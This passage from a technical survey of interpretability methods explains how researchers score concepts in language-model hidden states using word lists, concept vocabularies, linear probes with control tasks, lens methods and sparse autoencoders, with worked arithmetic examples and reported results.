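For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is about 75,000 for one word and 7,100 for 20.

The mean has no such advantage, but it varies more for small sets. If a researcher ranks hundreds of absent concepts by their mean scores, those with few names will tend to rank highest.

Word lists can differ greatly in length. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise dangerous requests before they reply. They applied a J-lens at the last position of the prompt and counted how many of the top 100 tokens at each layer were on each of six word lists. The safety list has 170 words for refusal, risk and illegality, while the list for softened wording has 16. If the top 100 tokens were drawn at random, the safety list would score, on average, more than ten times as high as the list for softened wording.

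A second version of the count gives the token at rank $r$ a weight of $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so the hundredth token counts 15% as much as the first. This reduces the influence of low-ranked tokens, but a longer list still has more chances to score.

Prosvirnin and colleagues solve the problem by comparing a list's scores only with the same list's scores on other requests. They computed the safety score for 313 dangerous requests and 320 harmless ones containing alarming words, and used AUC to measure how well the score separates the two groups. A fixed bonus for length raises every score equally, so it doesn't change the AUC. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.98 for four of the six models, but only 0.593 for a version of Qwen3-4B whose makers had removed its refusal direction.

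The AUC is less robust to changes in the word list than they describe. It is robust to a change in length alone, but adding words can still change the order of the requests if the new words respond to something else. Researchers also can't use AUCs to tell whether one state represents a person more strongly than a dog, because each list has its own scale.

### Correcting for the size of a set

To compare two different concepts, a researcher can measure how well sets of the same size score by chance. If $S(B)$ is the score of the set and $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ are random sets of $n$ words, the corrected score is

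$$S^*(B) = \frac{S(B) - \mathrm{mean}_k\, S(R_k)}{\mathrm{sd}_k\, S(R_k)}$$

The random words should match the real ones in frequency and number of spelling variants, since rare words would set the bar too low.

Two studies of concept training used controls of this kind. Zhang and colleagues replaced each set with unrelated words drawn from the pool of all synonyms. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) gave each position the complete synonym set of another position. The second control is better suited to readouts because the scores of words with similar meanings tend to rise and fall together, so the total for a coherent set varies more than the total for a random one. A threshold based on unrelated words would therefore produce too many false detections.

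Neither kind of random set corrects for counting one signal several times. At the coat, four random words might have a total probability of 0.04%, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. The person's 26% would still be twice the dog's 13%, even if all four of the person's words got their scores from the same direction.

Another correction compares the set with its own usual score. It applies to a whole set the adjustment that Holtzman and colleagues make for single answers:

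$$\ln P(B \mid x) - \ln P(B \mid x_0)$$

Here $x$ is the input of interest and $x_0$ is a neutral one. If we score a set of words, a shift from "guy" to "individual" in a formal context no longer matters, as long as the set contains both words.

The correction still lowers the scores of concepts that score highly on the neutral input, as the concept of people may when that input is a photograph. This is appropriate if the usual score is background noise, but not if ordinary street scenes lead the model to represent people who are out of view.

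A researcher can also score a set against a rival. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, did this to decide whether statements about photographs from Arab countries were true. They pooled five spellings of "True" (with and without a leading space, and in different capitalizations), pooled the corresponding spellings of "False", and took the difference:

$$\ln \sum_{w \in \text{True}} p_w - \ln \sum_{w \in \text{False}} p_w$$

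This difference doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, and the bonus for length cancels if the two sets have the same number of forms. The gender lists in the study of ambiguous workers had 21 words each for the same reason. If the sets differ in size, subtracting $\ln(n_1/n_2)$ has the same effect as comparing mean probabilities, which makes the person and the dog tie again.

With this score alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled all three statements correctly for 94.4% of 500 photographs. Pasa and colleagues raised the figure to 95.0% by combining the score with a multiple-choice question. Their ablations compare these two formats but don't compare five spellings with one, so the benefit of pooling spellings remains unknown. The method also depends on the word having a natural opposite. "False" is the opposite of "True", but "person" has no opposite, and "dog" can serve as the comparison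 only because there is a dog in the picture.

### Tokens that belong to several concepts

So far, each word has counted towards only one concept, but many words have several meanings. Donnelly and colleagues, for example, include "trial" and "score" among their words for evaluation, although "trial" could come from a report on a court case and "score" from one on a football match. A longer list is likely to contain more such words.

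A word can also mislead when its meaning is clear. Prosvirnin and colleagues list compliance words that should indicate willingness to carry out a request. Gemma 2 9B refused 95.8% of the dangerous requests, yet the compliance words were more common for dangerous requests than for harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.662. They attribute this to polite refusals, which also use helpful-sounding language.

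Accepting the first token of a longer word makes a list more ambiguous, because "care" then counts towards "careworn", "carefree" and "carelessness". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* avoids this by deriving a separate representation for each complete concept, so its Concept Lens can distinguish concepts that share a first token. A researcher using word lists has to decide how much an ambiguous token should count towards each concept. If it counted fully towards every one, a common token such as "un" could raise the scores of hundreds of concepts at once. Dividing it equally among them avoids that but creates another problem, which *Conceptizer* illustrates.

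### A vocabulary of 9,061 concepts

Conceptizer, published in October 2026, is a method for training language models to predict meanings as well as words. Zheng and Shani needed a fixed vocabulary of concepts that would work for any model. They started with nouns, verbs and adjectives from a collection of educational web pages and gathered up to 25 uses of each word. They then took possible replacements from two language models and WordNet, and used a third model, gpt-oss-120B, to judge which replacements would keep each sentence's meaning and grammatical form.

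The judge kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" from 43 candidate replacements for "safety" in a passage containing "practice the following sun safety tips". It rejected "security", which it accepted in 22 of the other 24 uses of "safety". The sets therefore contain contextual synonyms, which are tied to a particular use of a word.

Zheng and Shani then grouped these sets into concepts. First, they put overlapping sets for the same word together, so that each group represents one sense of the word. Next, they merged senses of different words if they shared enough members. For two senses with word sets $A$ and $B$, the condition was at least two words in common and

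$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge \frac{1}{3}$$

This produced 9,061 concepts from 88,367 uses of 5,939 frequent words. Each concept contains 2 to 169 words, with a median of 20. The merged concepts are looser than the judge's original sets. For example, concept 1450 combines a sense of "bulwark" with a sense of "defence", and contains "fortress", "bunker" and "moat" as well as "safety", "protection" and "security".

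To connect this vocabulary to a model, Zheng and Shani list the concepts $\mathcal{H}(v)$ that each token $v$ belongs to, either as a whole word or as the first token of a longer one. They divide the token's probability equally among those concepts with the membership weight

$$\omega_{vc} = \begin{cases} 1/|\mathcal{H}(v)| & \text{if } c \in \mathcal{H}(v) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and add up the contributions to each concept:

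$$p(c) = \sum_v \omega_{vc}\, p_v$$

Tokens without a concept go into a separate category, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

### How two likely words give an unlikely concept

After "practice the following sun", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32.1% each. Both belong to concept 1450, and together they have 64.2%. But "safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so their contribution to concept 1450 is only

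$$\frac{32.1\%}{9} + \frac{32.1\%}{22} = 3.57\% + 1.46\% = 5.03\%$$

"Prevention" and other members bring the total to 5.23%. Adding the probabilities of "safety" and the three replacements that the judge accepted for this sentence gives 66.4% for the same model prediction.

The missing probability goes to the words' other concepts, many of which have similar meanings, so probability is now split between overlapping concepts instead of between two synonyms. "Safety" and "protection" share five more concepts, which also get at least 5.03% each. One of them, concept 5336, gets 5.04%, slightly less than concept 1450.

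The equal division also limits how high a concept can score. Since a concept gets only a fraction of each token's probability, its own probability can't exceed the largest of those fractions:

$$p(c) \le \frac{1}{\min_{v:\, c \in \mathcal{H}(v)} |\mathcal{H}(v)|}$$

Concept 1450 can score at most 50%. Only one token in the Llama tokenizer reaches that limit, the fragment "safeg", which is on the list because the judge accepted the misspelling "safeguat". Even if the model were certain that the next word was "safety", concept 1450 would score only 11.1%. A concept whose main word has no other meanings would score 100% if the model were certain of that word.

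Comparing concepts could therefore be as unfair as comparing single words. A one-word readout penalises concepts with many names, while this formula would penalise concepts whose words also belong to many other concepts. The formula is safer for comparing the same concept across different inputs, since the weights stay fixed. A better way to divide words among concepts would use context, giving a larger share of "protection" to the concepts that fit a sentence about the sun. Zheng and Shani can do this in training because they know which word comes next. They choose the concept that contains both that word and the most accepted replacements. A researcher reading a hidden state usually has no such word to guide the choice.

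### Training models with concept sets

Some of the scoring rules above also serve as training objectives. For a set $B$ of acceptable words, Zhang and colleagues minimise the first of these losses and Iyer and colleagues use the second in one version of their method:

$$-\ln \sum_{w \in B} p_w \qquad\qquad -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{w \in B} \ln p_w$$

The first loss depends only on the words' total probability, so the model can put all of it on one word. For a given total, the second loss is lowest when all $n$ words are equally probable, so it pushes the model towards an even split, which lowers each word's log-probability by $\ln n$ compared with putting the whole total on that word. Training with the second loss could therefore make a model harder to read with a single word, even if it improves the model in other ways.

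In an example from Iyer and colleagues, a model was given the text "This word has appeared in 53". After ordinary training, its five most probable predictions were all forms of "articles". After concept training, the probability was spread over "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases". The second list is less repetitive, but its words are not synonyms.

Zhang and colleagues found that their models agreed more closely with human judgements of sentence similarity than models given ordinary training or trained with random sets. Iyer and colleagues report higher accuracy with concept training on seven classification tasks. However, they compare 32 concept-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with eight versions trained on single words, which gives concept training more chances to produce the best score.

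Conceptizer combines ordinary next-word prediction with a loss for the concept probabilities and a term that keeps other predictions close to the original model's. Zheng and Shani trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 families. On new text, the geometric mean probability of the accepted synonyms was 2.2 to 3.1 times as high as after ordinary training on the same training text. In the smallest Llama model, it rose from 0.216% to 0.464%. Training with another position's synonyms also raised it, to 0.313%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on having the right words.

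The gain varies, as the "safety" example shows. We can compare the total for "safety" and its three accepted replacements with the total after ordinary training.

| Model | Ordinary training | Conceptizer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| Falcon3 1B | 76.6% | 47.4% |

The total is higher in only one of the three models, even though this sentence was in the training data. In Llama, "safety" fell by more than "protection" rose. One reason may be that the loss rewards all the words of a concept, so it also raises "fortress" and "bunker", if only slightly at first.

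Conceptizer had the best average score in eight of the nine models on science questions and in eight on sentiment tasks. It made no consistent difference on commonsense questions. The gains over ordinary training were small, at 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points for science and 0.5 to 1.0 for sentiment, and they may not come from the synonyms. In the three smallest models, Zheng and Shani got similar results by giving extra weight to the original word at the same positions, even though this gave the synonyms less probability than Conceptizer did.

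All these results concern final predictions. Zheng and Shani don't use their concepts to read intermediate states, so any such use is an inference from the method. In principle, it would take one change to the formula, replacing the model's final probabilities with those of a lens at layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell(c) = \sum_v \omega_{vc}\, p_\ell(v)$$

Better training results wouldn't show that this readout is accurate, because training changes the model until its predictions fit the concepts, while a readout has to work on a model that wasn't trained on them. The readout would also have the same near ties between overlapping concepts and the same unequal limits on their scores.

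The vocabulary also covers only English and leaves out proper nouns, so it has no concept for Canada. Specialised terms such as "insulin" often have no accepted replacements either. A researcher still has to write the lists for these words by hand.

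## Learning a concept's direction from examples

A researcher can test whether a hidden state represents a person without listing any words for one. They collect photographs or sentences, label each by whether it shows or mentions a person, and look for a direction in the hidden states that separates the two groups. It doesn't matter which word the model would use for the person, as with the classifiers that Saini and colleagues trained on visual tokens. But the result depends on the labels and on anything else that the examples in one group have in common.

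### Two ways to find the direction

To train a linear probe, the researcher runs the model on the examples and records one hidden state $h_i$ for each, at a chosen layer. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a person and 0 otherwise. The probe has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and turns a state into a probability:

$$P(\text{person} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the model, to minimise

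$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln P_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-P_i) \,\big]$$

where $P_i$ is the probe's probability for example $i$. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples.

A difference-of-means direction requires no training. With $h^+$ for states from examples with a person and $h^-$ for the others, it is

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h^+) - \mathrm{mean}(h^-)$$

and a new state's score is $v^\top h$.

Suppose hidden states had only four coordinates, one for people in general and three that favour the words "man", "woman" and "skier" respectively. Three photographs labelled "person" give the states (2, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 1). Patches without people average zero on all four coordinates. Subtracting that average from the average of the three states gives the direction (2, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and all three people score 4.33. A pilot whom none of the three words describes has the state (2, 0, 0,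 0) and still scores 4.

A word's score varies more across the three people. If the row for "man" is (1, 1, 0, 0), the man scores 3 and the other two score 2. The direction learned from examples avoids most of that difference because all three people have the same label. It also gives the concept a single score, so there is no need to add up scores over a list of words, whose length could affect the total.

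An uneven mix of examples can restore some of the difference. If nine of ten training photographs show men and one shows a woman, the direction becomes (2, 0.9, 0.1, 0), which gives men a score of 4.9 and women a score of 4.1.

Scores for different concepts have no common scale, so scores of 4.33 for "person" and 3 for "dog" don't show that the person is more strongly represented. Researchers can compare how well each direction separates new examples, for instance by AUC. This comparison still depends on how hard the negative examples are, since dogs are easier to tell from cars than from wolves.

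### Labels and the company they keep

Learning a direction for "person" requires deciding which photographs show a person, and that decision can depend on the names annotators chose. COCO has one category for all people, but Visual Genome's annotators wrote a name for each box. Tang and colleagues used those names to define 1,000 visual concepts, counting a photograph as an example of a concept if a box with that name covered at least 1% of the image. Under that rule, a box labelled "man" doesn't make a photograph an example of "person", and the photograph may be used as a negative example. The ManyNames answers suggest that one annotator's choice of name is a poor guide to which photographs show people.

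Tang and colleagues fitted regions to these visual concepts, but in the language-model layers of Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B the regions barely separated examples from non-examples, with scores of about 0.51. The labels may have contributed to the low scores, and so may the method. Each region has to cover even the most extreme examples used to fit it, which makes it loose. Its axis is the average direction of the positive examples. The method doesn't subtract the average of the negative examples, so the axis also includes whatever all photographs have in common.

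Subtracting the negatives removes what both groups share, but keeps any other difference between them. Suppose 80% of the photographs with people show streets, compared with 20% of the others, and a street adds 3 to a fifth coordinate. The group averages on that coordinate are 2.4 and 0.6, so the direction's fifth component is 1.8. An empty street now scores 5.4, which is higher than the 4.33 for a person indoors. A trained probe can learn to ignore streets if its training examples include enough empty streets and people indoors. For a difference of means, the researcher has to balance the groups, perhaps by comparing patches on the man's coat with patches of the pavement beside him.

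Spurious cues are one reason a probe can work on one dataset and fail on another. In tests by Donnelly and colleagues, for example, the best probe for evaluation awareness did well on reasoning tasks but hardly better than chance on harmful requests.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from vectors produced by ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurs, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the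 real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly everything. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

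A probe that memorises its training words works only as a word list. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using its role in the sentence. Similarly, a probe trained on sentences about people could memorise that "nurse" and "tourist" refer to people and "kettle" doesn't. Testing the probe on words for people that never occurred in training, such as "pilot", addresses this problem because memorised labels don't help with new words.

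*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on the control task doesn't always mean that the probe memorised the labels. Its method, which uses prompts to probe a model, reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method tested, although another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the representation itself. Any labelling of words is easy to learn from a hidden state that identifies the word precisely.

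High selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as a sign that the representation encodes the property, can also be misleading. A probe that detects streets would do well on the real labels for "person" and badly on random ones, so it would look selective while detecting the wrong property.

A control for a particular cue has to preserve the cue's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, trained control probes on them, and subtracted their AUC from that of the real probes. The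 difference was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for photographs is to shuffle the "person" labels separately among street scenes and indoor scenes. If the real probe does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it has only learned to recognise street scenes.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its whole input. The model may never use the direction the probe finds.

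A probe and a vocabulary readout can give different results for the same internal state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues built difference-of-means probes for four properties, including whether a sentence is in the past tense and whether code is in Python. They removed each probe's component along its 25 main J-lens directions so that it wouldn't just duplicate the vocabulary readout. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. When they instead told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, the J-lens score for the property's name typically rose by several standard deviations, but the probe's score hardly changed.

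If people behave like these properties, a "person" probe could respond to the man's coat while no word for a person ranks highly, and "person" could rank highly when the model is only told to imagine one. A gap between the probe and the word is therefore weak evidence of synonymy unless the gap is smaller for concepts with only one name.

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change it. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length 1, they can remove it from a state:

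$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$$

If removing the component along this direction stops the model from answering "a man" when asked what is at the coat, and removing a random component of the same size does not, the direction matters for that answer. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information along other directions.

The effect of removing a direction can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences that implied a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and removed the J-lens direction for "France" from the earlier part of the range of layers where readouts are meaningful. The model could still name the country. But when asked for a country that the sentence was not about, it wrongly gave the implied one about five times as often as before. Testing only whether the model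 could name the country would have suggested that the direction was unused.

### Template Lens

Researchers can also get examples by having a language model write them. For their Template Lens, Gurnee and colleagues took about 12,700 common words and asked Claude for short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. They averaged the model's states at the ends of a word's passages to get $\mu_w$, subtracted the average $\mu$ for all words, and corrected for how the states vary:

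$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inversion stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions along which states vary a lot anyway. Without this multiplication, $t_w$ would be a difference-of-means direction.

The word can have any number of tokens, because the method doesn't use the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from "Russian" to "German". Making the same swap with the J-lens directions for the names' first tokens didn't produce this change.

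Like the tuned lens, Template Lens sometimes outputs the final answer too early. At the last layer, the model's next word appeared in the lens's top ten only 67% of the time, even when it was in the lens's vocabulary. A few words also ranked highly in many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them.

Template Lens doesn't merge synonyms. The templates for "person" and "guy" are probably similar, but each has its own score and place in the ranking. Passages that lead up to "guy" count among the comparison examples for "person", though they have little influence because the average covers 12,700 words. The formula doesn't require separate templates, so a researcher could average the passages for "man", "person" and "guy" into one. Using the same number of passages for each word would keep any of them from dominating.

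### Concept Lens

The Concept Lens in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes phrases that might describe a hidden state, then gives each phrase a direction and scores it, so the vocabulary isn't fixed in advance.

The method proposes phrases by taking likely first tokens from the top 100 entries of an ordinary lens. The model receives each token with the original prompt and completes it to a phrase of at most four tokens, so "black" might become "black hole". The method keeps up to 25 phrases per layer.

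To get a direction for a phrase $C$, it asks the model to remember the phrase and then adds the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The model reads the same sentence after every phrase, so differences in its states there come from the phrase. The direction is a weighted average of those differences:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the state at position $t$ of the sentence, $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position for 300 other concepts, and the weights $\alpha_t$ are larger for positions that best matched the J-lens directions of those 300 concepts. This is again a difference from a mean, but it uses one short prompt instead of a set of labelled examples.

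At a given layer, the method ranks phrases by how closely the mapped direction matches the mapped state:

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\ \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

It scores every vocabulary token by the same rule, so "black hole" is ranked against the whole vocabulary as well as the other phrases.

The main test used five models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,400 incomplete sentences, each with an unstated intermediate concept. The researchers tried Concept Lens with the J-lens and with R-lens, an August 2026 variant that improves readouts of early layers. The table shows averages over the five models.

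| Method | Right phrase among the candidates | Right phrase in the top ten | Top ten when researchers supply the right phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most failures happen because the right phrase isn't among the candidates to be scored. Template Lens's stored list of 38,400 phrases contained only a quarter of the answers. When the list included the right phrase, Template Lens ranked it in the top ten about 84% of the time. The gap between the methods is smaller in the last column, but even there Template Lens has a harder task, because it ranks the right phrase against 38,400 others instead of about 25.

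In all these figures, a sentence counts as a success if the right phrase appeared at any of 26 to 52 layers, depending on the model. At one fixed layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where first tokens become easy to read, Concept Lens produced the right phrase for only 1.1% of the sentences with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. When the researchers rephrased some of the sentences as requests for just the answer, the J-lens version succeeded in at most 4.2% of cases in Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% in the main test. They suggest the model may not form the intermediate concept under those prompts.

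The model has the original prompt as input when it proposes phrases, so it could infer the concept from the text. Qwen3.6-27B found the right phrase more often without a first token from the lens (61.7%) than with one from R-lens (43.0%), although the token helped the other four models. The scores still depend on the hidden state. When the researchers swapped the hidden states between paired sentences with different concepts and kept the candidate phrases fixed, the rate at which the right phrase ranked in the top ten fell from 71.1% to 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

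The directions also affect the models' answers. The researchers removed one concept's direction and added another's. They counted the swap as a success if the new concept's answer entered the top ten and the old answer left it. With the J-lens, the swap succeeded in 15.7% to 59.0% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 1.6% when they added random directions.

### One phrase, one direction

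Concept Lens removes duplicate phrases and phrases that are the beginning of a longer candidate. It doesn't group phrases with the same meaning, so "doctor" and "physician" would each have a direction, and one could push the other out of the top ten.

Allowing phrases may increase the number of competing names. In one example, the readout for a logical puzzle was "contradiction between the statements". "Conflicting statements" and "inconsistent premises" would describe it about as well, and such variants could fill the 25 places for candidates. Requiring an exact match makes this worse. The 25.7% coverage figure for Template Lens excludes aliases, so a stored synonym of the right answer counts as missing.

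One test shows that the method merges different tokenizations of a word. The researchers had split 500 single-token words, such as "airport", in two, and they also computed a direction for each word from both fragments together. In 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, this direction was closer to the J-lens direction of the original word than to that of any other word in the set. The average cosine with the wrong words was close to zero, but most pairs in a set of 500 words are unrelated, so this doesn't show how far apart synonyms are. Researchers could measure that directly by comparing the cosine between "doctor" and "physician" with the cosine between "doctor" and "lawyer". If synonyms are close, grouping candidates by cosine before ranking them would give each concept one place on the list.

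### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, choose the concepts' directions themselves and train a network to translate hidden states into them. They give each of 2,996 words a random code of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. Random codes of this length are nearly at right angles to each other. For the analogy "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso", they multiply the codes of each pair entry by entry and add the results:

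$$y = \phi_{\text{Denmark}} \odot \phi_{\text{krone}} + \phi_{\text{Mexico}} \odot \phi_{\text{peso}}$$

The sum is also rounded back to 1s and −1s. A network with 55 to 71 million parameters learns to predict $y$ from the language model's states just before the final word. Multiplying a code by itself gives all 1s, so multiplying the network's output by the code for Mexico gives the code for peso, plus noise. The probe outputs a word if the cosine between this result and the word's code exceeds 0.1.

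Bronzini and colleagues compared this probe with a logit lens on 114,099 analogies and six models. They matched the lens's tokens to their word list loosely, so that "pes" counted as "peso". Even so, the lens returned no concept in 29.5% of analogies on average, from 14.6% in OLMo-2 to 47.4% in Llama 3.1. The probe returned none in 12.2%. The probe recovered the missing word and its partner in 57.4% of the cases where the lens returned no concept.

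Synonyms probably explain little of this difference, since questions about a currency or a past tense usually have one right answer. The prompt's format matters more. For "king is to queen as son is to", OLMo-2's most likely next token was a question mark, and "daughter" ranked 37th. Llama 4 Scout often predicted a space.

The network may also supply some answers itself. It trained on the same word pairs that appear in the test, with only the sentence template changed, so it could read "Mexico" from the state and add "peso" from what it learned in training. Bronzini and colleagues ran controls with shuffled hidden states and with unrelated words, and the probe found the target in only 8% and 10% of cases, respectively. These results show that the probe needs the right state, but not that the state contains "peso". A control like Hewitt and Liang's would pair each country with a random currency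 and retrain the network. If the network still recovered the currency assigned to Mexico, it would be using pairs it had memorized. The main version of the method translates in only one direction, so it can't test whether changing the code changes the model's answer.

The random codes make synonyms as different as unrelated words. If the network can't decide between $n$ equally suitable names, its output is roughly the sum of their codes, and the cosine with each one is

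$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With twelve names for a person, each name has a weight of 0.29. That is more than the twelfth each would get in an even split of probability, and it still passes the threshold of 0.1. But "dog" could rank above all of them if the output also contains its code with more weight than any one name for a person. Giving "man", "person" and "guy" the same code before training would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which words share a code.

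## Learned dictionaries and trained describers

Probes and the random codes of the Hyperdimensional Probe require someone to decide beforehand which examples or words belong to one concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called a learned dictionary, from hidden states alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. Researchers can also have a second language model read the hidden state and describe it in sentences. Neither method has to score one chosen word, but the choice of words matters again when researchers name the directions or grade the sentences.

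### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero:

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; e_i^\top h + b_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature, weighted by these strengths:

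$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to minimise the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each state from only a few. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states.

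The earlier four-coordinate example shows which features give a low loss. The states were (2, 1, 0, 0) for a man, (2, 0, 1, 0) for a woman and (2, 0, 0, 1) for a skier, where the first coordinate stands for people in general. If the dictionary has room for only one feature for people, the best direction is again the average of the three states, and the feature's strength is about 2.08 for each.

The loss used to train a dictionary doesn't refer to words. If "man" and "guy" produce nearly the same hidden state, a second feature would barely reduce the reconstruction error, so one feature can respond to both. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in different languages. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to photographs of it, although they trained the dictionary only on text. They chose their main examples for being easy to interpret, so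 those examples don't show how often one feature covers all of a concept's names.

### When features split or absorb each other

A bigger dictionary can hold more than one feature for people. The table compares three possible dictionaries by what each needs to rebuild the skier's state, with every direction scaled to length 1.

| Features in the dictionary | Active for the skier | Total strength | Squared error |
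|---|---|---|---|
| One for people | People | 2.08 | 0.67 |
| One for people in general, three for the details | People, skier detail | 3.00 | 0 |
| Separate ones for men, women and skiers | Skiers | 2.24 | 0 |

The last two dictionaries both rebuild the state perfectly, but the last one has the lower penalty because it uses a single feature of strength $\sqrt5$, while the other uses two, of strengths 2 and 1. The loss is therefore lower when several specific features replace a general one, which researchers call feature splitting. As a result, the last dictionary has no "person" feature.

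Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the data also include a pilot with the state (2, 0, 0, 0). A general "person" feature is now useful, and it has a strength of 2 for the pilot. But the training loss is still lower when the skier feature alone rebuilds the skier, so the encoder can learn to switch the "person" feature off whenever the skier coordinate is active. A weight of −2 on that coordinate is enough. The "person" feature then detects the pilot and misses the skier, much as scoring only the word "person" can miss someone the model would call a skier.

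This arithmetic shows why the loss can lead to splitting and absorption, but it doesn't show how common they are in real dictionaries. The features that Templeton and colleagues describe vary in generality. Their dictionary with a million features has one for monuments and tourist attractions and another for transit infrastructure, while the one with 34 million has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge alone. They also found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary tends to have to be to give it its own feature. People come up often in text, so a large dictionary may have many features for kinds of people and none for a rare animal. Adding up the features for people would then raise the same problems as adding up words in a concept set.

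### How a feature gets its name

Researchers often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. They can then test the name by using it to predict where else the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this test can't distinguish what a feature represents from something that tends to accompany it. The other common approach is to project the feature's direction $d_i$ onto the vocabulary with a logit lens and read the top words, which again limits the description to a fixed list of tokens.

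Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, show how much the list matters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on image vectors from CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. They then gave each feature the name $v$ whose text vector $t_v$ was closest to its direction:

$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{v}\; \cos(d_i, t_v)$$

The candidates were the 20,000 most frequent English words. Two features each received a name for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the features received these more precise names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. A feature for Christmas trees was named "tree" with the original list, "christmas tree" with a longer one and "ornaments" with a shorter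 one.

The features stayed the same throughout. Different feature names in two studies are therefore weak evidence that their dictionaries differ, unless both studies chose from the same candidate names. Keeping only the closest name also hides near ties, so a feature that fits "man" and "guy" equally well will appear to match only one of them.

### Query Lens

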